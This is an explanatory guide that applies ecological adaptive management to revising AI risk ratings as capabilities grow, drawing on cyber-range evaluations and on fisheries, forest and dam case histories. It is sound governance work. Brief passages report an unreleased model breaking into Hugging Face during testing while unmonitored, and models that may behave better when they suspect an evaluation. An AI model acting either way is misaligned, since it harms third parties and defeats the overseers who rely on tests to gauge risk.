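# How to design organizational AI risk governance that keeps up with changing capabilities

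## Why AI risk ratings go out of date, and what adaptive management is

AI risk governance is the set of rules and roles through which an organization decides which AI systems it will build or use, and on what conditions. In most organizations, someone judges how much harm a model or a particular use of it could do and assigns a risk rating. The rating determines who gets access, what the system may do without a person's approval, and how closely staff watch it. A rating can go out of date because AI systems keep improving after it is assigned. Ecologists developed adaptive management in the 1970s for a similar problem, managing fisheries and forests that nobody fully understood and that kept changing.

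### Eight months of cyber testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability partly with "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into and take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. A full takeover involves 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model completed 16 steps on average. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that the test could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

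A company rating its own exposure that spring could reasonably have rated the risk of AI breaking into a well-secured network unaided as low. Meanwhile, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). It follows many good security practices, and its builders left no deliberate way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

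The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than planned. The result shows what the models can do for someone who gets past the safeguards, not what a member of the public could do with the product. A company needs to know this to rate its exposure to serious attackers. The low rating from April was no longer justified less than eight months later.

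Other measures also rose, some less abruptly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, reports a success rate on "Hard" challenges of 39% for GPT-6 Astra and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the harder "Elite" class. Outside security, scores on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test also rose quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that humans could solve all the test's environments at its launch that month, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The model was the same in both cases, so the thirty-point difference comes from the setup.

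### What a rating rests on

A *risk classification* is the risk level an organization assigns to a model, system or use, and it determines which *safeguards* the organization requires. A safeguard is any measure that reduces risk, such as access limits, misuse filters, security for the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) or human approval. Classifications save work because staff can look up a level instead of debating each case from scratch. But staff who remember the level can easily forget the reasons for it, which are mostly assumptions about the model, its tools and access, its users, and the safeguards around it.

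A model can change while its name stays the same. A later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier one, and also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed to complete, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Test results also depend on the tools and budget a model is given. In April AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have measured a lower level of capability.

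Assumptions about users can also fail. A developer may screen its customers and rate a model on the assumption that known criminals cannot get an account. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers have been using cheap open models and buying access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. The developer's screening does not cover people who buy access through a reseller.

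Safeguards can get stronger or weaker from one model to the next, so an old rating can be too strict as well as too lax. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests on the company's own set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model was therefore much better at both hacking and refusing to hack. These refusal rates don't settle whether the risk rose or fell, because that depends on what attackers can do with the 8.5% of requests that weren't refused and on what new jailbreaks they invent.

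An organization's AI risk ratings can go out of date even if the organization changes nothing, because attackers' models have improved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre writes in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### Adaptive management and its cycle

The founding text of adaptive management is *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, Bazykin and colleagues, 1978). Holling and colleagues objected to how governments handled dams, pipelines and pest control. Engineers designed a project, reviewers examined the finished design once for environmental harm, and everyone then treated the matter as closed. Holling and colleagues thought this required knowledge that nobody had. They argued that people know much less about an ecosystem than remains unknown,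 so a good policy should reduce uncertainty where it can and be designed to benefit from surprises where it cannot. They wanted managers to design some of their actions to produce information, and to plan monitoring and remedies from the start. Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, went further and argued that understanding would come from managing, treated as a continuing experiment, rather than from basic research or ecological theory.

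Adaptive management means managing an uncertain system by acting, monitoring the results against stated expectations, and changing the action accordingly. A hypothetical salmon river illustrates the steps.

Catches have fallen. The managers first agree on objectives, such as a living for the local fleet and enough spawning fish to sustain it. Then they write down competing models of how the river works. One model is that the fleet takes too many fish, and another is that warm water is killing the young. The models are useful because they predict different results from the same action. If the fleet halves its catch for four years, the overfishing model predicts many more spawners, while the warm-water model predicts hardly any change. The managers halve the catch and monitor the number of spawners, since that is where the models' predictions differ. They compare the count with both predictions,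 adjust the catch limit and their confidence in each model, and repeat the process.

Organizations can easily skip two steps, choosing what to monitor and stating what they expect. Holling and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen variable can show no change when drastic change is close. Lee (1999) argues in *Appraising adaptive management* that an explicit model provides the baseline for surprise, and that without surprise people's understanding doesn't grow. De Zoete's remark about Zero Energy describes such a surprise. If the forecast had included a date and a success rate, the institute could also say how wrong the forecast was and which belief about AI progress to revise.

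The same cycle works for AI risk ratings. If a model fails a long hacking task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too small a budget. Testers can distinguish between these explanations by raising the budget tenfold. The April results favor the second, because performance was still climbing at the budget limit.

### Active, passive, and trial and error

In the *passive* form, managers adopt the best-supported explanation, act as if it were true, and revise it when results contradict it. In the *active* form, they choose actions partly to learn from the results. On the salmon coast, active managers would halve the catch in some rivers and leave it unchanged in similar ones. If spawners then recovered in both groups of rivers, they would know that the catch limit was not the cause.

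Passive managers could not tell whether their actions caused an improvement, and they can easily mislead themselves because people usually step in when things are at their worst, after which things tend to improve anyway. Lee calls the resulting false lessons "superstitious learning". He considers experiments the remedy, but they are slow and costly because they need a clear hypothesis, control over other influences, and repetition.

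Under passive management, an organization might let a coding agent merge its own changes because its best current estimate is that this is safe, then withdraw the permission if errors rise. Under active management, it would grant the permission to three teams, withhold it from three comparable teams, and compare the number of errors in each group with a forecast written beforehand.

Unlike adaptive management, trial and error does not include a forecast. Someone tries something, notices a problem, fixes it, and applies the fix to similar cases. Much AI policy grows this way, one rule per incident. Trial and error does produce knowledge, though Lee notes that the knowledge may be inconsistent. Holling and colleagues set three conditions for it: "The experiment should not, ideally, destroy the experimenter", it should cause no irreversible change, and the experimenter must be able and willing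 to start again. Lee considers adaptive management suited to situations where laboratory precision isn't possible and trial and error is too dangerous, although he says it has had more influence as an idea than in practice.

### Who does the rating, and the terms they use

A *developer* trains a model, and a *deployer* uses one in its own work or products. OpenAI is a developer, and a hospital that drafts its letters with an OpenAI model is a deployer. Some companies are both. The developer can retrain the model, test it with safeguards off, or withdraw it. The deployer usually sees only the finished product, but it decides which data and accounts the product can access. The same model may therefore deserve a low risk rating for drafting letters and a high one for administering a network.

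A *safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy for assessing severe risks and matching safeguards to them. Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Each centers on a commitment to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain ability. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability, described in the framework, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability, which the company assigned to GPT-6.2 Astra at its launch in November 2026. Constantin reports that AISI found its results consistent with that rating.

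A developer that waits until a model reaches the threshold before acting will be late. It needs a *trigger point*, which is a value or event, chosen in advance, that starts a specified action and normally comes before the threshold. If the threshold is "takes over a hardened network unaided", the trigger might be "completes half the steps in any run", and the action might be to start building the stronger safeguards. The distance between the trigger point and the threshold is the *safety margin*. It has to cover the *response time*, which is the total time from a change in capability to working safeguards, including the time to detect the change, decide on a response and implement it.

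Average steps completed is a *leading indicator* because it changes before the outcome people are worried about. For example, models were getting halfway through The Last Ones before any model finished it. Reported break-ins are a *lagging indicator* because they change only afterwards. Every such number depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. A *scheduled review* of a rating happens at a set time, while an *off-cycle review* is triggered by an event such as a new checkpoint.

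### Where the comparison with ecosystems holds, and where it strains

In both fields, managers must act before they understand the system, and the system may give little warning before it changes. Holling and colleagues describe ecosystems that absorb a series of small disturbances with no sign of danger, until one more flips them into a different state. Zero Energy showed a somewhat similar jump, from no successes with one model to only successes with the next. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a plain-language summary of Holling's book from the research institute that hosted much of the work, describes how investing in a program makes people committed to it, which makes the program hard to change. A company that has built a product around a "low risk" rating can have the same trouble revising that rating.

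The obvious difficulty in applying adaptive management to AI is speed. IIASA's model timetable for a major assessment starts on 1 January, includes workshops in February, April and September, and ends with a final report on 31 December. Monitoring of the chosen policy comes after that. If an assessment of AI hacking had followed this timetable in 2026, its last workshop would have taken place before the most important result came out.

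Testing may also change a model's behavior, whereas measuring a forest doesn't change how it grows. Current models sometimes note in their written reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results understate the risk.

Risk ratings also go out of date because people find new ways to attack the safeguards. Holling and colleagues describe a partly similar case in Peru's Cañete valley, where cotton farmers turned to new insecticides in 1949. Production rose by half, but the spray also killed the pests' natural enemies, and six new pests appeared. Within six years the original seven pests were developing resistance, while farmers cut the interval between sprayings from two weeks to three days. Insects adapt by blind selection over generations, but attackers can read a developer's published safeguards, trade methods and try again the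 same afternoon. This is one reason OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes retesting the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, nobody can get them back. An experiment that risks this fails Holling's condition that experiments leave no irreversible change. Active experiments are therefore suitable where the worst outcome is tolerable, such as merging code that someone can revert, but not for deciding whether to leave dangerous weights poorly guarded.

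Finally, evidence about what a model can do is much quicker to collect than evidence about what happens once people have it. Laboratory tests of a model can be repeated more easily than experiments on a river. For example, AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy 12 times during a four-day test period. The effects of a release are harder to replicate, because a developer releases only a few leading models a year and no one can observe the same world without them.

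## What the record of adaptive management shows

Ecologists have tried to practice adaptive management since the 1970s, and some of the harshest critics of the results helped invent the method. Most programs that were called adaptive management never ran an experiment, and those that did often had trouble with monitoring. An organization that uses the method for AI risk ratings can expect similar trouble, but it can learn from where those programs went wrong and why a few did not.

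### How often anyone ran the experiment

In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, Walters (1997) reports that over 20 years he had taken part in 25 exercises to plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts. Seven led to fairly large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed, with adequate controls and replication. In two other cases the planners couldn't find a practical experiment to run. The rest had either vanished or got stuck refining their models.

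Ten years later there had been more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, on problems ranging from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (Walters, 2007) classed most of them as failures because they never put an experimental program in place. The handful that did had serious monitoring problems.

A literature survey by Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), *Adaptive management of biological systems*, gives a similar picture. They started with 1,336 articles on ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation that used the term "adaptive management". Only 61 claimed to describe it in practice, and these covered 54 separate projects. They found quantitative results for 27 of the projects. Only 13 compared their results with an underlying model of how the system worked. (The abstract describes the 13 more loosely,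 as the projects with published monitoring data.) Most of the 13 had run for ten years or less.

In *Adaptive management*, Rist, Campbell and Frost (2012) reviewed 187 papers from 2009. More than half recommended adaptive management, usually in passing, and 15 reported using it. On average, those 15 described fewer than five of the method's eight components, and they most often left out involving outsiders and repeating the cycle. Nine reported success, but none compared its results with what another approach would have achieved.

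These surveys measure whether managers carried out adaptive management, not whether it works when they do. They also miss agencies that adapt without publishing, although Westgate and colleagues think the shortage is real. Lee's answer to whether it works was "We do not know yet." His best example came from Australia, where Keith Sainsbury of the research agency CSIRO began work in 1988 on a declining fishery for bottom-dwelling fish. Sainsbury set out four rival hypotheses and calculated beforehand that one set of experiments could quadruple the expected value of the catch. Over about ten years, the experiments produced strong support for one hypothesis and regulators changed the rules.

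### Gaps in monitoring

Nine failures recur in the case histories, and three of them concern evidence. Experiments are too small, too short or unfunded; people explain away surprises; and nobody uses the results.

Controls and repetition make an experiment expensive to monitor. Walters observes that agencies usually respond by shrinking the experiment rather than looking for cheaper ways to monitor it. In British Columbia, for example, researchers paid fishing-lodge owners to record catches on more than a dozen experimental lakes. California law required an adaptive approach to evaluating marine protected areas. Walters recalls in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* that many people helped choose the sites, but few showed any commitment to monitoring whether the sites did any good.

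Small experiments can also lead to the wrong conclusion. On Canada's Fraser River, Walters and a colleague proposed cutting the sockeye salmon catch to see whether the population would rebuild. Government biologists offered instead to change the number of spawning fish at one or a few sites, which would have cost the fleet much less. Walters objected that many old spawning grounds stood empty, and that fish might recolonize them only if numbers rose across the whole river. He had seen pink salmon do something similar. A landslide had shut them out of the upper river, but in the early 1950s observers saw a few thousand spawners in one upstream tributary, and by the late 1980s several million were returning. Researchers running a five-year study at the start of that recovery could easily have dismissed it as trivial.

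When results contradict expectations, people with a stake in the old policy often have another explanation ready. In British Columbia, the share of hatchery-raised coho and chinook salmon that survived at sea began to fall in the mid-1970s. Supporters of the hatcheries blamed changes in the ocean, while others suspected that the hatcheries were releasing more fish than the ocean could feed. Releases and ocean conditions had changed over the same years, so old data couldn't settle the argument. An experimental cut in releases might have settled it, but Walters estimated that this would cost $10 million to $100 million a year in lost catches.

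Some organizations collect data but don't use it. For *Rethinking Social Barriers to Effective Adaptive Management*, West, Schultz and Bekessy (2016) interviewed an ecologist they call June, who ran monitoring for an Australian land agency with several thousand sites. When she arrived, June found what she called "little hobby projects". A staff member who liked snakes, for example, might go out every few weeks and count them under logs. Hardly anyone collated the results or used them to change how the agency managed a site.

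### Institutional inertia

The other six failures concern how institutions behave, and the simplest is delay. *Deconstructing Adaptive Management* (Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai, 2006) says that some senior managers like the method because it lets them postpone hard decisions, often leaving them for someone else. *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* (Doremus) warns that it can give agencies an excuse to put off unpopular limits on economic activity.

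Agencies can also delay action by studying a problem endlessly, which looks more respectable. In seven of the cases Walters counted, the agencies followed the first model with years of baseline surveys and increasingly complex simulations. At one workshop, an agency representative called the models on the table "toy models" that "real models" should eventually replace. Walters doubts that more detail would help much. A forecast of young fish multiplies the number of eggs by a survival rate for each stage of life, so if one rate is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast is too, however precise the others are. Several models can also fit the same historical data but predict different futures. The decline of wading birds in the Florida Everglades fits a model in which water management caused it, but it also fits the idea that better nesting sites on the Atlantic coast drew the birds away, which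 more simulation of the Everglades cannot rule out.

Managers also fear visible failure. Officials in California had a reserve of water they could release when fish needed it. Doremus reports that they were reluctant to use it, in case the fish needed it more later. Each decision to hold back was easy to defend but taught them little about when releasing water helped the fish.

Another failure is to follow a rule without testing it. Westgate and colleagues found two farming papers that used the term "adaptive management" for continually adjusting fertilizer to match monitoring data. The farmers changed the dose, but nobody tested whether the rule that set it was right.

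Programs also stall when nobody with authority leads them. June's manager thought the monitoring program would last only if the agency signed off on it and published it. The agency never signed off, but June kept the program going for about seven years, with one colleague for part of that time. Walters lists a lack of leaders willing to do the hard work as one of three main causes of failure, along with a lack of resources for monitoring and decision makers' unwillingness to admit uncertainty.

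Finally, people affected by a program can work around it. In *Governing for Learning*, Johnson and Pine describe how Congress, after decades of lawsuits, authorized a committee of federal, state, tribal and private representatives to advise on the Missouri River's recovery. Independent scientists built enough trust to move some recommendations forward, but some members worked outside the committee to restrict what it could achieve.

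### The Northwest forests

In 1994 the US government began carrying out the Northwest Forest Plan, which covers 24 million acres of federal land in California, Oregon and Washington. Its designers faced a bitter conflict over old-growth forest and endangered species and feared making things worse. According to *Adaptive Management of Natural Resources* (Stankey, Clark and Bormann, 2005), they put about 80 percent of the region into reserves and added restrictive standards for work on the ground. They also admitted that they didn't know enough, so they designated ten "adaptive management areas", about 6 percent of the land, where foresters could try different practices, test the standards and work with local people in new ways. After each round of monitoring and evaluation, officials could confirm the standards or change them.

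Opinions of the outcome differ. Five years in, Lee wrote that the Forest Service was really doing ordinary planning plus trial and error, and that "adaptive" had become a buzzword. Bormann, Haynes and Martin (2007), in *Adaptive Management of Forest Ecosystems*, cite ten years of evidence and call the plan an exception to the general lack of evidence that adaptive management works in large forests. Westgate and colleagues counted the plan among their 13 projects, but they couldn't find out whether it had a rigorous statistical method for interpreting results. Lee was judging the plan as a set of experiments, and someone who asked only whether a huge agency had kept monitoring and reviewing might well judge it more favorably.

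From the start, the caution that put most of the land in reserves also made experiments harder to justify, and the freedom to experiment applied to only a small part of the region. Officials could revise the standards when the evidence called for it, but they didn't have to make a decision on a fixed date, which would have been a stronger arrangement.

### Glen Canyon Dam

In 1996 the US Department of the Interior released a flood from Glen Canyon Dam in northern Arizona, upstream of the Grand Canyon, to rebuild habitat along the river. Researchers monitored the results closely. Walters notes that the effects of such floods on sediment movement and beach formation can be seen within days or weeks. Fish populations can take a decade or two to respond fully, and by then much else has changed.

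There is also only one such river, so managers can't flood half the Grand Canyon and leave the other half as a control. Westgate and colleagues explain that researchers there have to write down several competing models and see which best fits what happens after each release. That can work, but it is slow when each release is a single observation and people disagree about whether to allow the next one. Releasing water in seasonal peaks, to mimic a natural river, costs several million dollars a year in lost power at each dam affected. Doremus reports that the US Fish and Wildlife Service was reluctant to authorize experimental high flows because they might harm a protected snail, the Kanab ambersnail. The harm to the snail was much easier to picture than the value of what managers might learn from a flood.

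Meanwhile, the reservoir behind the dam has dropped and the water has warmed, so more non-native fish can pass downstream. Managers now worry that smallmouth bass will establish themselves below the dam. Johnson and Pine observe that institutions in this position tend to demand a single authoritative prediction of how bad the invasion will be, and would prefer managers to test rival hypotheses and specify in advance how they will respond to the results. Years of learning about sandbars do not settle a question about bass, and a company that has spent two years refining its tests for one AI risk can face the same problem when a new model raises another.

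### Duck seasons since 1995

Since 1995, US managers have set each year's duck-hunting rules through a formal learning cycle called adaptive harvest management. Doremus explains that nobody knew at the start whether hunting increased total duck deaths or mostly killed ducks that would have died of something else. A long season would shrink the population if hunting added deaths, but managers could allow more hunting with little effect on the population if it replaced other deaths.

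The managers keep several population models and give each one a weight, which is the probability they currently assign to it. Each year they compare the models' predictions with what they observe and update the weights by Bayes' rule:

new weight of a model = (old weight × likelihood of the count under that model) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all models)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each start with a weight of 50 percent. The "added deaths" model predicts 8 million ducks next spring, and the "replaced deaths" model predicts 9 million. The survey finds 8.8 million, with a typical error of half a million either way. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that count is about 3.3 times as likely under the second model as under the first, so the second model's weight rises to 3.3 ÷ (3.3 + 1), or about 77 percent. The managers then choose the hunting season with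 the best expected result across both models. The next year starts from the 77 percent weight, so the managers keep what they have learned. One unusual year shifts the weights but doesn't settle which model is right.

Westgate and colleagues credit the duck program with all six steps they looked for, including regular monitoring and changes in practice in response to it. They credit the forest plan and Glen Canyon with fewer. Johnson and Pine call the duck program a rare success, though Johnson has been writing about it since the 1990s and isn't a neutral judge. "Success" here means that the cycle has kept running and informing decisions. There is no comparison case in which North American duck seasons were set another way, so we can't tell how many more ducks or satisfied hunters the method produced.

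The program seems to have worked largely because it was tied to a recurring decision. Managers have to set a hunting season every year whether or not they have learned anything, so there is always a decision that new evidence can inform. They choose from a limited set of rules, and the models make different numerical predictions about a population that the managers already need to count. Glen Canyon had rival models but few chances to test them. The forest plan had places to experiment, but its standards could stay in force each year without anyone choosing them again.

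The duck managers still had trouble with the parts of the program that the yearly cycle didn't test. They had set out to maximize the sustainable harvest, but eventually realized that hunters cared more about taking part in hunting and enjoying it. The models could improve every year without revealing that the goal was poor. In 2012 a revision of the continent's waterfowl plan called for managers to integrate hunting rules with habitat programs. According to Johnson and Pine, separate authorities still run the two, and the basic restructuring has yet to happen.

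### "AM Lite" in court

US agencies promise adaptive management in many of their plans, and opponents sometimes sue over those promises. Law professors Robert Fischman and J.B. Ruhl examined 53 court decisions involving some aspect of the practice. They found that agencies often settled for what the professors call "AM Lite", a version that hampers managers' ability to learn as they go. Indiana University's *Study cites gap between theory and practice in natural resource management* (2015) describes three of the cases.

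A judge rejected a plan for irrigation systems in California's Central Valley because it had no thresholds to trigger extra protection if an endangered fish lost too much habitat. Another judge blocked an agency from removing protection for grizzly bears. The agency had promised procedures to follow if the bears' food supply shrank, but hadn't shown that any of them would work. In a case about dams on the Columbia River, the judge criticized "vague" promises to take unspecified action if certain conditions arose.

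Lawsuits are a biased sample because people sue over plans they object to. But Doremus points out that US courts defer heavily to agencies on scientific questions, which makes these rulings stronger evidence. A judge doesn't need to understand fish biology to notice that a plan has no trigger point, or doesn't say what the agency will do when one is reached. An outsider can check an AI company's safety framework for the same gaps.

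Fischman and Ruhl recommend steady funding to carry out a plan as well as to write it. Fischman doesn't think adaptive management costs more overall, but he says it needs a constant stream of money for monitoring, "which is not how agency funding typically works."

### Incentives or ignorance

Johnson and Pine think this record owes more to managers' incentives than to their misunderstanding of the method. A manager who runs an open experiment has to admit not knowing the answer, publish a prediction that may turn out wrong, and show critics what the agency is doing. Lee similarly argues that the benefits of learning are uncertain and come later, while an embarrassing disclosure may come soon. Managers are therefore tempted to call a program adaptive while avoiding real tests, and this may be the sensible choice for their own careers. Johnson and Pine add that promotions reinforce the habit,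 because an agency that rewards compliance more than candor will, over time, fill its senior posts with people who are good at compliance. An AI company can create a similar incentive if it blames staff who raise a model's risk rating for the delayed launch.

Discounting future benefits also makes experiments harder to justify. Planners commonly use rates of 3 to 6 percent a year. A dollar's worth of better fishing in 20 years is then worth 55 cents today at the lower rate and 31 cents at the higher, while the cost of the experiment must be paid now.

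Refusing to experiment can be expensive too. Nuclear plants on New York's Hudson River killed fish larvae by drawing them in with their cooling water. The operators could have coordinated their refueling shutdowns to test how much this mattered, which would have cost several million dollars a year. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers, which could have cost $1 billion. Walters points out that even a 10 percent chance of having to build the towers meant an expected cost of $100 million, though he admits that the companies had no objective way of knowing whether the chance was 10 percent.

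I find the record hard to explain by ignorance alone.

Walters and other skilled modelers took part in his 25 exercises, yet most of them never led to an experiment. But cost and real difficulty could also explain much of that, and Doremus argues that managers acting in good faith may be unable to learn what they need in time. Johnson and Pine's paper is a commentary based on long experience, and it does not compare agencies that reward managers for changing their minds with agencies that punish them for it. Johnson and Pine also say that confusion about the method is common among senior administrators. They recommend both training staff and changing how agencies evaluate managers, because they expect either reform to fail without the other.

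### Agreeing on the questions first

Lee also thinks the disputing parties should agree on which questions they want answered before anyone starts an experiment, a step most programs skipped. Agencies usually begin with a plan instead, and ask experts to find an approach everyone can accept. The experts may clear up some misunderstandings, but the real conflicts remain, and the losing side then sees the science as a weapon against it. People who fear the "wrong" answer can usually interfere with an experiment enough to keep it from producing a reliable answer.

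This happened on the Great Barrier Reef, where researchers wanted to test the effects of fishing by treating some reefs differently from others. Walters reports that environmental groups bitterly opposed the plan. They wanted more reefs closed, and argued that computer models could evaluate the effects of fishing.

Lee would have the parties bargain first to agree on a list of factual questions they all want answered, even if they don't share long-term goals. An unwelcome result is then somewhat harder to dismiss, because the people it disappoints helped choose the question. Johnson and Pine suggest that when groups disagree about what an action will do, the program can include each group's prediction as a rival model, provided it is plausible. Groups that disagree about which outcomes matter need to negotiate, because monitoring can't settle that.

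Lee acknowledges that bargaining can fail when the parties have no common ground. It can also succeed and still leave nobody willing to pay for the monitoring, as with California's protected areas. In an AI company, the equivalent of this bargaining would be for the safety team and the product team to agree before a test on what result would raise a model's rating, since afterward each team already knows which answer it would prefer.

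### When the method suits a problem

Gregory and colleagues suspect that many failures come from applying adaptive management to the wrong problems. They, Doremus and Johnson and Pine each offer screening questions, which overlap enough to combine into six:

1. Does the same kind of decision come up repeatedly? A permit to fill one wetland is final, but an agency that issues many such permits can use the results of early ones to decide later ones.
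2. Would a better answer change what the organization does? If it would choose the same safeguard either way, learning more is a waste of money.
3. Can monitoring supply the answer in time for a later decision?
4. Does the decision maker have the authority and practical control to change course?
5. Do the main parties agree on the objectives well enough to accept a result they dislike?
6. Can everyone live with a failed trial, and is there a rule for stopping it early?

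Johnson and Pine advise considering another method if the answer to any of their screening questions is no. The case of Pacific halibut shows why the sixth question matters. Scientists had long argued over whether fishing or the environment drove swings in the number of young fish. Continuing to fish hard while the stock was falling could have settled the argument, but Walters considered that experiment too costly and risky.

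Johnson and Pine also exclude problems of "deep" uncertainty, where people don't know what they don't know and so can't write down plausible rival models. Some questions about future AI systems may be of this kind, but many everyday ones aren't. A company that decides each quarter how much its coding agent may do without approval can probably answer yes to all six questions. But if it replaces the underlying model every two months, the third answer depends on whether lessons about the old model still hold for the new one.

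## Step one: write each risk classification so that it can be revised

A company can rate the risk of a model alone, a model with its tools and access, or one use of a model. That choice affects which changes are easy to miss, and it partly determines whether a lesson about an old model applies to its replacement.

### Model, system or use

Developers usually rate models, because one set of tests then covers every customer. They rate each new version, but nobody has a reason to revisit a rating when a customer connects an existing version to its email server. Developers can partly avoid this problem by rating a model at its strongest. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in September 2026, it meant that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". New tools are unlikely to change that rating, but it is little help to a customer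 whose copy can only edit text.

A company can instead rate a system, meaning the model plus its tools, access and safeguards. It will then notice when the model gains new tools or access, but it can miss changes in how people use the system. For example, staff may come to trust the system and stop checking every answer, or a tool meant for engineers may spread to the sales team. A system rating also doesn't cover the risk that someone steals the model's weights and runs them without the safeguards.

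Deployers often rate the risk of each use, such as drafting letters to patients, because managers approve each use. The supplier can then replace the underlying model without anyone reviewing the rating. Rating each use separately also hides risks that several uses share. For example, twenty uses rated "low" can all fail at once if they depend on the same model. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) advise developers to ask whether failures could be correlated across high-stakes settings.

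Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mixes these units. One threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns what a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree do. The threshold for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to act autonomously and deceptively. If staff gave a model with that capacity more access, it could cross this threshold without becoming more capable.

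Laws can also classify models by the computing power used to train them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, uses training-compute thresholds, while the company's Preparedness Framework does not. A classification based on training compute does not change when someone gives the finished model a new tool, because the tool adds no training compute.

Deployers will probably find it most useful to classify the risk of each system in each of its uses. They should also keep a separate record for each model and link it to those classifications, so that when a supplier changes a model, someone can find every use that depends on it.

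### What the record contains

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model at the time. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation was that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If a written record had linked that estimate to the decision not to monitor, anyone who found evidence against the estimate would have known which decision to question, even though writing the estimate down would not have made it correct.

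RAND, a US research institute, developed *assumption-based planning* for this kind of problem in its work for the US Army. Planners list what an existing plan assumes, including things so familiar that nobody has written them down. They identify the *load-bearing assumptions*, whose failure would force a significant change in the plan, and ask which of these could plausibly fail while the plan is in use. For each one that could, they choose a *signpost*, an event or measurement that would show the assumption is becoming less safe. They also plan how to keep the assumption true and how to limit the damage if it fails anyway.

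An assumption behind an AI risk rating is load-bearing if, were it false, the risk level or a required safeguard would have to change. This usually includes "the agent has no password for live systems" but not "the model writes good English." Listing only load-bearing assumptions keeps the list short enough for people to read. Some signposts are events, such as someone issuing the agent a password, and others need a numerical trigger point, which step two covers.

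A revisable record needs at least seven entries: the risk level, the threat it concerns, the evidence, the assumptions, what would prove each assumption wrong, an owner and an expiry date. Adaptive management adds an eighth, a forecast of what will happen before the record expires.

The risk level is more useful if staff record it both before and after safeguards. If a filter fails, they can then look up the level before safeguards to see how much risk the filter was preventing. OpenAI's first framework scored models both ways, and the company would deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a later process in which an internal group reviews separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk.

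The record should also allow "we can't rule it out" as a level. When OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026, it had only preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. It confirmed the rating two weeks later. With a form that offered only "yes" and "no", someone would have had to guess in the meantime.

Evidence needs a date, a model version and a note on elicitation. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which give the company's view of its models' risks, describe those models as of a stated date no more than 30 days before publication. Barrett and colleagues recommend recording which safeguards the organization considered and why it chose the ones it did, so a successor can see whether a safeguard that was once too expensive has become affordable. They also advise tracking important risks that nobody can measure yet. An entry that reads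 "not tested" is better than no entry, because readers may take a gap to mean there is no problem.

Barrett and colleagues want developers to update their main risk assessments whenever they decide whether to proceed with a major stage of development or deployment. A deployer may not face such a decision when its supplier changes a model. An expiry date on the permission creates that decision, as long as the permission lapses unless the owner renews it. The standards in the Northwest Forest Plan had no expiry date.

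### How developers define their levels

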